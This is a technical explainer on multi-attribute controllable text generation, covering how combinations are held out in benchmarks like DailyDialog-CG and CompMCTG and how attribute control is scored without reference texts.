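# Steering language models to unseen combinations of attributes, and measuring that control without reference texts

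## What it means to control several attributes at once

Controllable text generation is the study of how to make a language model write text with chosen properties, such as an emotion, a topic, a language or a length. Much of the work has dealt with one property at a time, but users often want several at once. A customer-service reply, for example, may have to be polite, short and in Spanish. This creates a further problem, because training data rarely contain every combination. A model may have learned to write happy replies and to write questions without having seen any happy questions in training.

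*Seen to Unseen* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from everyday dialogue. One speaker smells food and asks what is for breakfast. The other says they made a big breakfast because they got up so late, and lists scrambled and soft-boiled eggs, French toast and buttermilk pancakes. The next reply should have the attributes (happiness, question), meaning that it should sound happy and ask something. One model wrote "Wow! You really went all out with it! Did you make any coffee?", which does both. The human reply in the dataset differs by only two words. Another model began "That sounds like a great breakfast!" and went on to promise an omelet, which sounds happy but asks nothing. A made-up reply such as "I ate an hour ago" would do neither.

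Emotion and dialogue act (what an utterance does in the conversation) are both *attributes*. Happiness is a *value* of emotion, and question is a value of dialogue act. The pair (happiness, question) is a *combination*. *Controllability* is the degree to which an output shows the requested values. Researchers don't all use these terms. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "aspect" for attribute and "attribute" for value. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavior" for both.

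### The task and its compositional condition

An ordinary dialogue model draws a reply *r* from p(r | d), the probability of each possible reply given the dialogue history *d*. A controlled one draws it from

p(r | d, a, b)

where *a* is the requested value of one attribute and *b* the requested value of another. Further attributes lengthen the list after the bar.

To test generalisation, Zeng and colleagues require that no combination of attribute values appear in both the training and test data. This condition alone is too weak, since a test combination could be new merely because one of its values is new. Zhong and colleagues therefore also require every value in a test combination to occur in some training combination. In their example, the training texts are labelled (positive, male) and (negative, female), and the test combination is (negative, male), so "negative" and "male" both occur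 in training but never together.

The example also shows why the task is hard. In those two training combinations, every negative text is also labelled female, so the model cannot learn from this data which features of the writing belong to which label. *Compositional generalisation* means succeeding under both conditions.

### Three kinds of novelty

In the literature, "unseen" refers to three situations, all named by Radevski and colleagues: new combinations of known values, new values, and a new number of attributes. Only the first meets the two conditions above.

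The standard split of ConvAI2 tests how models handle new values. The dataset comes from a chatbot competition in which each speaker has a persona, a short written description of a character. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) lists 1,155 personas for training, and 100 new ones each for validation and the hidden test. A model that does well on this split can use a description it has never read before, which is closer to reading comprehension than to recombination.

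The number of attributes can differ between training and testing. In a side experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on four persona sentences at a time and then supplied five. Radevski and colleagues trained on pairs of behaviors and tested on triples.

Their experiment also shows how the kinds get mixed. It uses fifteen behaviors from four categories (languages, word counts, letter cases and sentence counts). The method learns one input vector per behavior, then an "and" vector that joins them. Eleven behaviors were used to train the "and" vector; German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences were not. The results call a pair "unseen" if it includes at least one of those four, which the model has learned individually but never in combination. Pairs of the other eleven count as "seen", because training covered every such pair across categories. The test therefore includes no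 new pair whose two behaviors both appeared in other training pairs. The default training included no triples, yet the results still have a "seen" column for them, which means only that each behavior in the triple took part in the pair training. An "unseen" score from this experiment therefore doesn't measure the same thing as one from Zeng and colleagues.

### Labels and persona sentences

Attributes also differ in how many values they have. *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), the source of the breakfast conversation, has attributes with few values. It contains 13,118 dialogues of about eight turns each, collected from websites where learners practise English. Three annotators gave every utterance a dialogue act and an emotion. The four acts are inform (giving information), question (seeking it), directive (requests, instructions and suggestions, among others) and commissive (accepting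 or rejecting a request or suggestion, and making offers). The six emotions are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, with "other" for everything else. The annotators agreed 78.9% of the time, so the human labels leave some doubt about what a given reply shows.

About 83% of the utterances fall under "other". Bothe (2021), in *Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts for Conversational Analysis in Daily Dialog Data*, counted how the remaining 17,407 spread over the 24 combinations:

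| | Inform | Question | Directive | Commissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 615 | 174 | 132 | 101 |
| Disgust | 291 | 30 | 18 | 14 |
| Fear | 106 | 27 | 21 | 20 |
| Happiness | 7,830 | 2,158 | 1,476 | 1,421 |
| Sadness | 809 | 190 | 95 | 56 |
| Surprise | 1,122 | 565 | 72 | 64 |

(Li and colleagues give a total of 74 for fear, but their percentages fit the 174 in this table.) Every combination occurs in this dataset, so a combination is unseen in an experiment only if the experimenters kept it out of training. But the examples are spread very unevenly, with happiness accounting for 74% of the emotional utterances and the six rarest combinations totaling 130 examples.

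ConvAI2 builds on a dataset of persona sentences introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018). Crowdworkers each invented a character in five sentences of at most fifteen words. Their example was a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing an assigned character. To turn this into a control task, Zeng and colleagues treat each sentence as a value and its position in the list as the attribute. They use position for convenience, since the second sentences of two personas have no more in common than the second sentence of one and the fourth of the other.

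The set of values is now very large. If no sentence repeats, 1,155 personas supply 1,155 values for each of five places, and free recombination would give about two quadrillion characters. This rules out some methods because they would need too many parameters. Zeng and colleagues calculated that a separate set of trained vectors for every persona sentence would need more than 200 million parameters, while the whole model being controlled has 117 million. The same design needs 0.84 million for the ten labels of DailyDialog.

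Meeting the request also means something different for personas than for emotions and acts. An utterance in DailyDialog has one emotion and one act, and a good reply shows both. But people don't mention their whole persona in one turn. In another published example, the persona writes poetry, likes black, sings in a punk band, skates and wants to visit the UK. The conversation has turned to hobbies, and the human reply mentions only the poetry and the skating. For personas, then, controllability partly means choosing what fits and not contradicting the rest, so a score that rewarded using all five sentences would reward an odd reply.

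### Five families of control

A *control code* is a label in the input that specifies which value the model should produce. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text prefixed with codes such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews", so that it learned p(x | c), the probability of a text *x* given a code *c*. They also got coherent output by mixing codes from unrelated parts of the data, such as a diet forum and English–German translation, but they present this as an illustration, not a measurement. Zeng and colleagues kept the name CTRL for a much smaller dialogue model that they fine-tuned with codes for several attributes at once. From here on, "CTRL" means this dialogue model, which wrote the omelet reply.

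*Soft prompts* replace the words of a prompt with trained vectors. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) learns the vectors by backpropagation and leaves the model's weights fixed. *Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains one soft prompt per value for a frozen GPT-2 and places two in a row to combine values. This worked, but the text became less fluent, and the prompt nearer to the text had more influence. DCG, which wrote the coffee reply, uses one network to produce the vectors for all values.

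A third family leaves the language model alone and reweights its choice of the next word with a *classifier*. In the method of Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, the classifier reads an unfinished text and estimates whether the finished one will have the value *a*. Bayes' rule then gives

P(next word | text so far, a) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × P(a | text so far, next word)

To control a second value *b*, one multiplies by the output of a second classifier. This is exact only if the two attributes are independent given the text. The DailyDialog counts give some reason to doubt that they are, since 31% of surprised utterances are questions, compared with 17% of happy ones. Once most of a reply is written, its words may explain this link between emotion and act, but at the first word there is little text to explain it. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) uses the same product to control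 emotion and act together, with an exponent that sets how strongly each classifier influences the reply and that changes from word to word. The number of available classifiers has also grown. *C3TG* (2025) describes a system that selects the ones it needs from 17 attribute dimensions.

*Written instructions* work on a modern chat model without further training. The user adds, for example, "Answer in German. Use 70-90 words." to the prompt. Radevski and colleagues call this the default way to steer a model towards several behaviors in practice, and point out that most earlier work on combined steering did not compare its methods with it. Its known weakness is that two wordings of the same instruction can give different results.

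To make a *steering vector*, researchers usually record a model's internal activations with and without the wanted behavior and take the difference, which they add back to the activations during generation. In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) take a similar approach. They train small add-on modules separately for sentiment and for topic, then sum the modules' outputs inside the model to control both. They regard each module as a steering direction learned through training.

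These families differ in when they first combine attribute values. CTRL and DCG learn from examples that carry several labels at once, which Zhong and colleagues call joint training. Separately trained prompts or modules are combined only after training, so every combination is new to them, and the distinction between seen and unseen combinations has to be defined in some other way. A classifier method can belong to either group, depending on whether it uses one classifier trained on the attributes jointly or a separate classifier for each attribute.

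### Why some combinations always stay unseen

Six emotions and four acts make 6 × 4 = 24 combinations, few enough to collect examples of each. But the number of combinations multiplies with each added attribute, and ten attributes with five values each give 5^10 = 9,765,625. At a hundred examples per combination, the small scheme needs 2,400 labelled replies and the large one nearly a billion. Even 17 on-or-off attributes make 2^17 = 131,072 combinations.

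Covering each value at least once takes far fewer combinations. In the small scheme, six well-chosen combinations contain all ten values and leave 18 combinations unseen. In the large one, five combinations contain all fifty values if no two of them share a value, and they leave 9,765,620 combinations unseen.

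## Choosing which combinations to hold out

Results on unseen combinations depend heavily on which combinations researchers leave out of training. The same model can lose almost nothing on one split of a dataset and several points on another.

### Two dialogue datasets with one split each

Zeng and colleagues made two datasets for such tests from DailyDialog and ConvAI2, adding "CG" for "compositional generalisation" to each name. For DailyDialog-CG, they used each utterance that had an emotion and a dialogue act as a reply, and everything said before it as the dialogue history. They trained on 18 of the 24 combinations and tested on the other six. For ConvAI2-CG, they used the first four utterances of each conversation as the history and the fifth as the reply. Each combination in ConvAI2-CG is a whole persona of four or five sentences.

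| | DailyDialog-CG: examples | Combinations | ConvAI2-CG: examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 12,504 | 18 | 18,000 | 11,566 |
| Validation | 1,390 | 18 | 2,000 | 1,883 |
| Test | 1,970 | 6 | 2,000 | 873 |

(The paper also gives a total of 14,879 examples for DailyDialog-CG, but the three parts add up to 15,864.)

All validation examples have combinations that also occur in training. This prevents researchers from using the test combinations to tune a model, but it also means they tune it for combinations seen in training.

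There are 134,596 ways to hold out six of the 24 combinations, and Zeng and colleagues give no rule for their choice. The most common combination, (happiness, inform), must be among the 18 in training, because it has about four times as many utterances as the whole test set.

ConvAI2-CG has 12,439 combinations in training and test together, while ConvAI2 lists only 1,155 personas for training, so the same persona sentences must recur in many combinations. If some combinations differ only in the order of their sentences, they count as new because position is the attribute, but the model needs to do little new to handle them.

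### CompMCTG

Zhong and colleagues built a larger benchmark, CompMCTG, from four collections of reviews:

| Dataset | Reviews of | Attributes (number of values) | Combinations | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fyelp | restaurants | sentiment (2), gender (2), cuisine (5), tense (2) | 40 | 70,000 |
| Amazon | products | sentiment (2), topic (6) | 12 | 120,000 |
| YELP | businesses | sentiment (2), person (2), tense (2) | 8 | 24,000 |
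| Mixture | films, hotels, tablets, cars | sentiment (2), topic (4) | 8 | 4,800 |

Unlike in DailyDialog, every combination within a dataset has the same number of texts, for example 1,750 in Fyelp. Bing and Shao (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Control* that this makes the attributes independent, so knowing the sentiment of a Fyelp review doesn't help you predict its gender label. The attributes may not be independent in the texts that remain after some combinations are held out.

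CompMCTG has three protocols for removing combinations from the training data. *Hold-Out* leaves out one combination, trains on the rest, repeats this for every combination and averages the results. This takes 68 training runs per method across the four datasets. Zhong and colleagues call this "overly cumbersome" and advise researchers with limited resources to focus on the other two protocols.

*Few-Shot* trains on the fewest combinations that still cover every attribute value. This minimum equals the number of values of the largest attribute, so training includes 5 of 40 combinations in Fyelp, 6 of 12 in Amazon, 2 of 8 in YELP and 4 of 8 in Mixture. In one Mixture split, the training texts are negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets, and positive reviews of cars. The model then has to write a positive film review, although every positive text it trained on was about a car.

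YELP is even more extreme because its two training combinations share no values. They might be (positive, singular, past) and (negative, plural, present), for example, which makes the labels as hard to tell apart as in the example of (positive, male) and (negative, female). Few-Shot also leaves less training data than Hold-Out (8,750 texts compared with 68,250 on Fyelp), which may partly explain a low score.

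The benchmark also includes two models that aren't trained on the reviews, LLaMA-2 7B and ChatGPT, which instead get five example texts in the prompt. For a seen combination, all five examples have that combination. For an unseen one, Zhong and colleagues draw the five from across the training set. They also replace the names of values with codes such as "cuisine-0", so the model has to infer from the examples what each code means. But five examples often don't include every requested value, and the model can't infer the meaning of a code whose value is missing. For example, when Hold-Out removes one Amazon combination, only one of the other eleven has the same topic, so the prompt will lack that topic more than half of the time. For these two models, a drop from seen to unseen combinations therefore reflects both failed recombination and missing information.

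### Halves that differ as much as possible

The third protocol, *Attribute Compound Divergence* (ACD), trains on half of the combinations and tests on the other half. Fyelp alone has about 138 billion such splits, too many to try. ACD searches for splits whose training and test halves contain different pairs of values.

It does this by counting pairs. For a set C of combinations with m attributes each, the frequency of the pair (a, b) is

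f(a, b) = 2 × (number of combinations in C that contain both a and b) / (m(m − 1)|C|)

where |C| is the number of combinations in the set. Each combination contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so f is simply the pair's share of all pairs in the set. If p is this share in the training half and q the share in the test half, the divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

with the sum running over all pairs. D is 0 if every pair is equally frequent in both halves, and 1 if the halves have no pair in common. The number α lies between 0 and 1.

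YELP is small enough to work out by hand. Three digits can represent the sentiment, person and tense of each combination, so 000 is (positive, singular, past) and 111 is (negative, plural, present). Each half has four combinations with three pairs each, which makes 12 pairs per half, so a pair that occurs once in a half has a share of 1/12. With α = 0.5, each term in the sum is √(pq).

Suppose the training half is {000, 011, 101, 110}. Sentiment and person take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each, and they do so in the test half as well. The same is true of sentiment and tense, and of person and tense. All 12 possible pairs have a share of 1/12 on both sides, so

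D = 1 − 12 × 1/12 = 0

The test combinations are new, but any two of their values have already occurred together in training.

If the training half is {000, 001, 110, 111}, sentiment and person always match: positive texts are singular and negative ones plural. In the test half they never match, so these pairs add nothing to the sum. The eight pairs that involve tense still occur once in each half, which gives

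D = 1 − 8 × 1/12 = 1/3

With {000, 001, 010, 100}, no training combination has more than one 1. Any two attributes take the values 00 twice, 01 once and 10 once in training. In the test half they take 11 twice, 01 once and 10 once. The halves share only 01 and 10, which makes six pairs over the three choices of two attributes:

D = 1 − 6 × 1/12 = 1/2

No permitted half of YELP has a higher D. Training on {000, 001, 010, 011} would give a D of 2/3, but this half is not permitted because it contains no negative text, and every attribute value has to occur in training.

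For larger datasets, Zhong and colleagues use a hill-climbing search that starts from a random split and moves combinations between the halves as long as this raises D. They average the results over ten splits each for Fyelp and YELP.

Amazon and Mixture have only two attributes, so each combination is a pair. The two halves of a split share no combination, so they share no pair either, and D is 1 for every split. ACD therefore has nothing to maximise, and the benchmark uses the Few-Shot splits for these datasets. The same goes for DailyDialog-CG, where D is 1 whichever six combinations one leaves out.

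### A condition that ACD leaves out

The idea of maximising divergence comes from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, who studied the translation of questions into database queries. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and then face "Who produced Inception?". They set α to 0.1 for combinations of elements, because they cared more about whether a combination occurs in training at all than about how often. Suppose a pair makes up 10% of the test half but only 1% of the training half. It adds 0.079 to the sum with α = 0.1, and only 0.032 with α = 0.5. (In the YELP example α makes no difference, since any pair that the halves share occurs once in each.)

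Keysers and colleagues also required single elements to be about as frequent in the test set as in training. They measured the difference with the same formula, applied to single elements with α = 0.5, and allowed a divergence of at most 0.02. Otherwise a model could fail because the test set contains many elements that were rare in training, rather than because it couldn't combine them.

ACD has no such requirement, which matters in the YELP example. In the half with D = 1/2, each attribute has the value 0 in three of the four training combinations but only one of the four test combinations. The divergence of single values is 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13. Every permitted half of YELP with D = 1/2 exceeds the 0.02 limit. Among halves that use all values equally often, D can't exceed 1/3.

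### The relative gap

To compare methods, Zhong and colleagues express the loss as a share of the seen score:

relative gap = (seen accuracy − unseen accuracy) / seen accuracy

Trained classifiers judge accuracy, which is averaged over attributes. On Fyelp's ACD splits, CTRL's accuracy fell from 69.22% to 65.31%, a relative gap of 5.65%. DCG's gap was 1.97%. With random halves of the same dataset, both models' gaps were close to zero.

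This may be because random splits leave out few pairs of values. Fyelp has 42 possible pairs, each occurring in at least four combinations, and a random half of the combinations misses fewer than two pairs on average. The test combinations are therefore mostly new arrangements of pairs seen in training, much like the YELP half with D = 0. Zhong and colleagues conclude that random splits grossly underestimate the problem. This seems right for most practical uses, because gaps in real data are rarely random. For example, a company that has no angry letters in Spanish lacks them for every topic and length.

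But a higher D doesn't always make a test harder. D measures how different the two halves are, so we need an experiment to find out how hard the test is. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply as the divergence of combinations rose. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo found the reverse in their own data in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026). They trained small models to translate sentences into logical formulas. Phrases like "the pizza in the oven" occurred only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. When they added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, test accuracy rose from 1.7% to 92.4%. They also cite work on images in which models handled new combinations better when trained on more colours. By that logic, an attribute with many values could be easier to recombine than one with two.

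A model can also have a small gap because it barely controls the attributes even in seen combinations. For example, PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust a model's activations as it generates text, has the smallest average gap in CompMCTG, 3.66%. Its average accuracy was about 41%, almost the same as the 40.8% that text ignoring the request entirely would average (42.5% on Fyelp, 33.3% on Amazon, 50% on YELP and 37.5% on Mixture).

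Chance accuracy also makes the gaps of better methods look smaller. Subtracting it (42.5 points) from both of CTRL's scores on Fyelp leaves a drop from 26.7 to 22.8 points, which is a loss of 15% instead of 5.65%. For DCG, the same calculation gives 5.5% instead of 1.97%.

### Gaps without any failure to combine

PPLM's accuracy on Fyelp was at chance, but its relative gap was still larger than CTRL's. The gap was 8.31% on the ACD splits and 15.15% with Few-Shot, where CTRL's was 13.95%. Since PPLM wasn't responding to the requested attributes, its gap must come from something other than a failure to combine them.

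The likely source is the uneven use of values. Suppose a model ignores its instructions, and the classifier labels 75% of its texts "male". If 75% of the seen requests and 25% of the unseen ones ask for "male", the model scores 62.5% on seen combinations and 37.5% on unseen ones. In such a case the two scores always add up to 100%. PPLM's scores on the ACD splits were 52.75% and 47.25% for gender, which add up to 100%, and 54.55% and 45.27% for tense, which add up to 99.82%.

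Bing and Shao met a similar problem when they reused Fyelp. One of the methods they tested, classifier inversion, produced text with almost no trace of the requested values. They found that a Hold-Out split with one fixed unseen combination can inflate the unseen score, because the method looks successful if the classifiers happen to assign that combination to its usual output. They therefore consider ACD more reliable and describe it as free of this artefact.

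Using a single ACD split reduces the problem of the lucky combination but doesn't remove it. In the paper's own results on the ACD split, classifier inversion with LLaMA-3.2 1B scored 34.5% on seen combinations and 50.8% on unseen ones. The average is 42.6%, almost exactly chance, so the 16-point advantage for unseen combinations probably comes from the split as well.

### When the unseen combinations are simply harder

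Even if a model responds well to requests and the attribute values are balanced, some combinations are harder to write than others. An angry question may be easier than a fearful promise. If the researchers happen to hold out the harder combinations, the score on unseen combinations will be lower for that reason alone.

Suppose a model trained on all combinations scores 70% on one group of combinations and 60% on another. Researchers then train a new model without the second group, and it scores 70% on the first and 58% on the second. The new model's scores on seen and unseen combinations differ by 12 points, but leaving the second group out of training lowered the score on that group by only two points.

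The comparison of seen and unseen combinations on DailyDialog-CG is open to this objection because it rests on one fixed split. CTRL's accuracy for dialogue acts was 9.65 points lower on the six unseen combinations than on the seen ones, but nobody has shown how a model trained on all 24 would do on those six. The test examples also have somewhat shorter dialogue histories than the training examples (69.6 against 77.6 on average). However, DCG's accuracy for acts fell by only 0.11 points on the same six combinations, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

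Rotation solves the problem more directly. In Hold-Out, each combination is unseen in one run and seen in all the others, so hard combinations affect the seen and unseen scores equally. Rotation also deals with the lucky combination of Bing and Shao, since a method that always writes the same kind of text will match some held-out combinations and miss the rest. ACD could get the same benefit if researchers trained on each half in turn and averaged the results, though this would take twice as much training.

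Another solution is to train a second model on all combinations and score it on the ones held out from the first. CompMCTG includes such models. Averaged over the four datasets, CTRL scored 79.10% when trained on all combinations and 75.09% on the unseen combinations of Hold-Out. This 4.0-point difference is close to the 3.8-point difference between seen and unseen combinations within Hold-Out, as expected if rotation has evened out the difficulty. For ACD the comparison is less fair, because the model trained on all combinations also has twice as many texts. Training both models on the same number of texts would make it fairer.

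Plain instructions can help check, with less compute, whether the held-out pairs are harder in themselves. Radevski and colleagues sort their results for written instructions into the same "seen" and "unseen" pairs as the results for their trained vectors, although the instructions involve no training on pairs. If instructions also do worse on the "unseen" pairs, those pairs are probably harder.

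None of these checks helps if the scorer itself is less accurate on unusual combinations. *ConTSG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generating time series from descriptions, corrects for this by dividing the accuracy on generated samples by the accuracy on real ones. If a scorer recognises 80% of real samples of a combination and 60% of generated ones, the corrected score is 0.75. This would also work for text if researchers have kept real examples of the held-out combinations.

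## Scoring an attribute without a reference text

Researchers mostly measure controllability with a *scorer*, an automatic model that checks a reply against the request, such as whether it is happy, asks a question or fits a persona. They use scorers because a reply's similarity to the *reference text*, the reply that a human gave in the same conversation, is a poor measure of control. Dialogue research took the method of comparing replies with reference texts from machine translation.

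### Why overlap with a reference doesn't measure control

BLEU, the best-known measure of overlap, looks for a reply's words and short word sequences in the reference. If P_n is the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU-N = b × (P_1 × P_2 × ... × P_N)^(1/N)

where *b* is below 1 for replies shorter than the reference and 1 for all others. METEOR is a similar measure that also matches synonyms and different forms of a word.

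In the breakfast conversation, the request was (happiness, question), and the human reply was "Wow! You really went all out! Did you make any coffee?" Here is how three other replies compare with it:

| Reply | Happy | Question | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wow! You really went all out! You did make coffee." | yes | no | 0.90 |
| "That sounds like a great breakfast! I'll make a big omelet ..." | yes | no | 0.07 |
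| "Yum, pancakes! Can I have some?" | yes | yes | 0 |

The second reply is CTRL's; the other two are made up. The only reply that meets the whole request ranks last because it shares no word with the reference. The first reply uses only words from the reference but contains no question. Counting two-word sequences as well doesn't solve the problem, since the first reply still has a BLEU-2 of 0.67.

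Comparing replies with a reference text can also produce misleading scores in real conversations. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. The human reply was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The reply "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is just as reasonable but has a BLEU of 0. In another example, a Twitter user has never felt sadder, and the proposed reply is "i'm just so happy for you". Human raters gave it a low score, but measures that compare word embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of words) gave it a high one, probably in part because "happy" is close to "welcome", which the reference contains. A measure that misses such a mismatch can't show whether a model controls emotion.

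Liu and colleagues also asked volunteers to rate how appropriate replies were, using 100 replies from each of two datasets. On Twitter conversations, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.36 for BLEU-2 and 0.19 for METEOR, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. On technical support chats, it was 0.04 for BLEU-2 and 0.06 for METEOR. The raters agreed well with each other, with a correlation of about 0.95 between two random halves of the group.

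Results for persona dialogue are no better. On ConvAI2, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports a correlation with human evaluation of −0.88 for BLEU-4 and −0.32 for METEOR, so higher overlap tended to accompany worse ratings. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) illustrates how this can happen. If the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", a reply that only changes "Yes" to "No" has a BLEU of 89 out of 100. "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip" scores 3 against a reference with much the same meaning.

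One remedy is to collect more references. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write four more replies for each of 6,740 dialogue histories from DailyDialog. They compared each model reply with the closest of the five references. This raised the rank correlation between BLEU-2 and human ratings from 0.03 to 0.21.

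Adding more references improves the measurement of quality, but not necessarily of control. In one example, someone reports a break-in to the emergency services. The original reply is "When was this break-in?", and the other valid replies include "Was anything stolen?" and "I will send someone right away." If a model was asked for a question but replied with that last sentence, which is a promise, it would still get a perfect score. To avoid this, every reference would have to show the requested combination, but DailyDialog has very few human examples of some combinations.

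All of these studies tested whether replies were appropriate or good, not whether they showed a requested value. Zeng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by reporting both overlap and control on the unseen combinations of DailyDialog-CG. When they removed the part of DCG's soft prompt that carries no attribute information, BLEU-1 fell from 26.33 to 19.18, while the accuracy of dialogue acts rose from 38.98% to 41.83%. CTRL had a higher BLEU-1 than the same model fine-tuned without control codes (24.76 against 21.64), but a lower accuracy for acts (33.50% against 35.66%). Overlap and control can also differ when models turn structured facts into sentences. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) includes an output with 80% of the requested facts and a BLEU of only 0.06 out of 1.

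Overlap with a reference text is still useful for some measurements. Zeng and colleagues report BLEU and METEOR as measures of text quality, not control, and overlap can also detect style. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), BLEU told styles apart with 73% accuracy, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1, though the difference was within the noise in the hardest of the three settings. But these methods all need a reference, and often there isn't one. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) point out in *APM* that chatbot users read replies but don't write them, so no text shows what the ideal reply for a given user would have looked like.

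### The options without a reference

Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, and Zeng and colleagues, with a method called Multiple Attribute Evaluation (MAE), developed scorers specifically for controlled text. The other common options are more general tools:

| Scorer | Input | Output | Training it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | reply | one value from a fixed list | labelled texts for each attribute |
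| Embedding similarity | reply and persona sentence | a similarity | none beyond a pretrained encoder |
| Entailment model | reply and persona sentence | implied, contradicted or neither | labelled sentence pairs on any subject |
| CTRLEval | text and a sentence with a gap | share of probability on the requested value's word | none beyond a pretrained model |
| MAE | reply, value and a template | probability of "yes" | soft prompts |
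| LLM judge | text and written instructions | a grade or verdict in words | none beyond a general-purpose model |
| Rule | text | a count, or pass or fail | none |

### A classifier for each attribute

For DailyDialog-CG, Zeng and colleagues use one classifier for emotion and another for dialogue act. Both are versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained model that processes text but doesn't generate it. To make each one, researchers add an output for each value of the attribute and train the model on labelled texts. The classifier then assigns one value to each generated reply, and accuracy is the share of replies whose assigned value matches the requested one.

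A model can reach a fair accuracy without any control, as PPLM's results on CompMCTG showed. DialoGPT, the dialogue model on which CTRL and DCG build, scored 50.36% for emotion and 27.82% for acts without being told which values to produce. It can match many requests without seeing them because the conversation often suggests the emotion. CTRL's 67.34% for emotion is 17 points higher than DialoGPT's score, and its 33.50% for acts is less than six points higher.

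Classifiers also make mistakes on human text, which limits the score a model can reach. The two RoBERTa classifiers of Shin and colleagues correctly labeled 89.66% of the emotions and 80.60% of the acts in human replies. A model that controlled acts as well as the human writers did would still score only about 80% on acts.

Shin and colleagues also left out utterances without an emotion, so their classifier must assign one of six emotions to every reply, even "The train leaves at nine." If it labels neutral replies as happy by default, a bland reply passes whenever a happy one is requested.

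Some methods, such as FUDGE, use classifiers to steer the model, so Shin and colleagues trained separate classifiers for scoring. If one classifier did both jobs, the model would choose words that raise that classifier's output, including words that do so only because of its errors. The score would then rise without any real improvement in control.

The main drawback of scoring with a classifier is that it needs labelled data for every attribute, ideally from the same kind of text as the texts to be scored. Ke and colleagues trained a topic classifier on news items. It was right 91.54% of the time on news, but its scores for generated texts had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings.

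### Similarity and entailment for persona sentences

A classifier with a fixed list of outputs would need a separate output and separate examples for each of the thousands of persona sentences in ConvAI2. Zeng and colleagues instead compare the reply directly with the persona sentences, in two ways.

Embedding similarity uses an encoder to turn the reply and the persona sentence into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is close to 1 if the vectors point in nearly the same direction. This method needs no labelled examples, but it largely measures whether two sentences are about the same thing, so "I like to skate" and "I can't stand skating" are likely to have similar vectors.

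On ConvAI2-CG, this score depends little on control. CTRL, which receives the persona, scored 65.20 out of 100, while the same model fine-tuned without any persona scored 65.48. Fine-tuning had taught the second model to imitate how people in the dataset talk, which was enough to get a similar score.

Some encoders capture style instead of content. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) compares scorers for personalised text in ten languages and includes two of these encoders, but only for English. Style encoders suit attributes such as formality better than facts about a character. They measure the distance to a sample of the desired style, so they still need a text for comparison.

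The second method is textual entailment, in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This can distinguish "I like to skate" from "I can't stand skating". It also gave CTRL a higher score (77.65) than the model without a persona (69.50). But DialoGPT, which had neither a persona nor training on the dataset, scored 72.47.

It is hard to score a persona sentence that a reply neither implies nor contradicts. Most sentences will be like this, since good replies use only part of a persona. If these sentences count as consistent, "That sounds fun" gets full marks for almost any persona. If only implied sentences count, a good reply that uses two of a persona's five sentences gets 40%.

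Neither measure tests whether the reply suits the conversation. Zhang and Traum describe a dialogue in which one speaker has just said they work as an electrician in Texas. The model continues, "I'm a recluse and I build robots. I'm trying to be my body double." This follows the assigned persona closely and would probably score well on both measures, but it makes no sense at that point in the conversation. In Zeng and colleagues' own check, neither measure agreed with human ratings of persona control.

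### CTRLEval: filling a gap

CTRLEval needs no labelled examples. To test whether a text has a certain attribute value, it adds a sentence with a gap and uses PEGASUS, a language model pretrained to fill in missing text, to score the words that could fill it. To check for positive sentiment, for instance, it can add "It was ..." after the text and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. Ke and colleagues call each combination of a sentence and its label words, here "good" and "bad", a pattern.

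Let P_j(a) be the probability that the model fills the gap in pattern *j* with the word for value *a*. The score from this pattern is

s_j = P_j(a) / Σ P_j(a′)

where the sum runs over all values of the attribute. The weight of the pattern depends on the same sum:

w_j = Σ P_j(a′)  and  β_j = w_j / Σ w_k

where the second sum runs over all patterns. The final score for attribute relevance is

S = Σ β_j s_j

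Suppose the requested value is "positive" and there are two patterns. In the first, "good" has a probability of 0.06 and "bad" 0.02. The score is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. In the second, both words have a probability of 0.01, so the score is 0.5. The sums are 0.08 and 0.02, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The result is

S = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70

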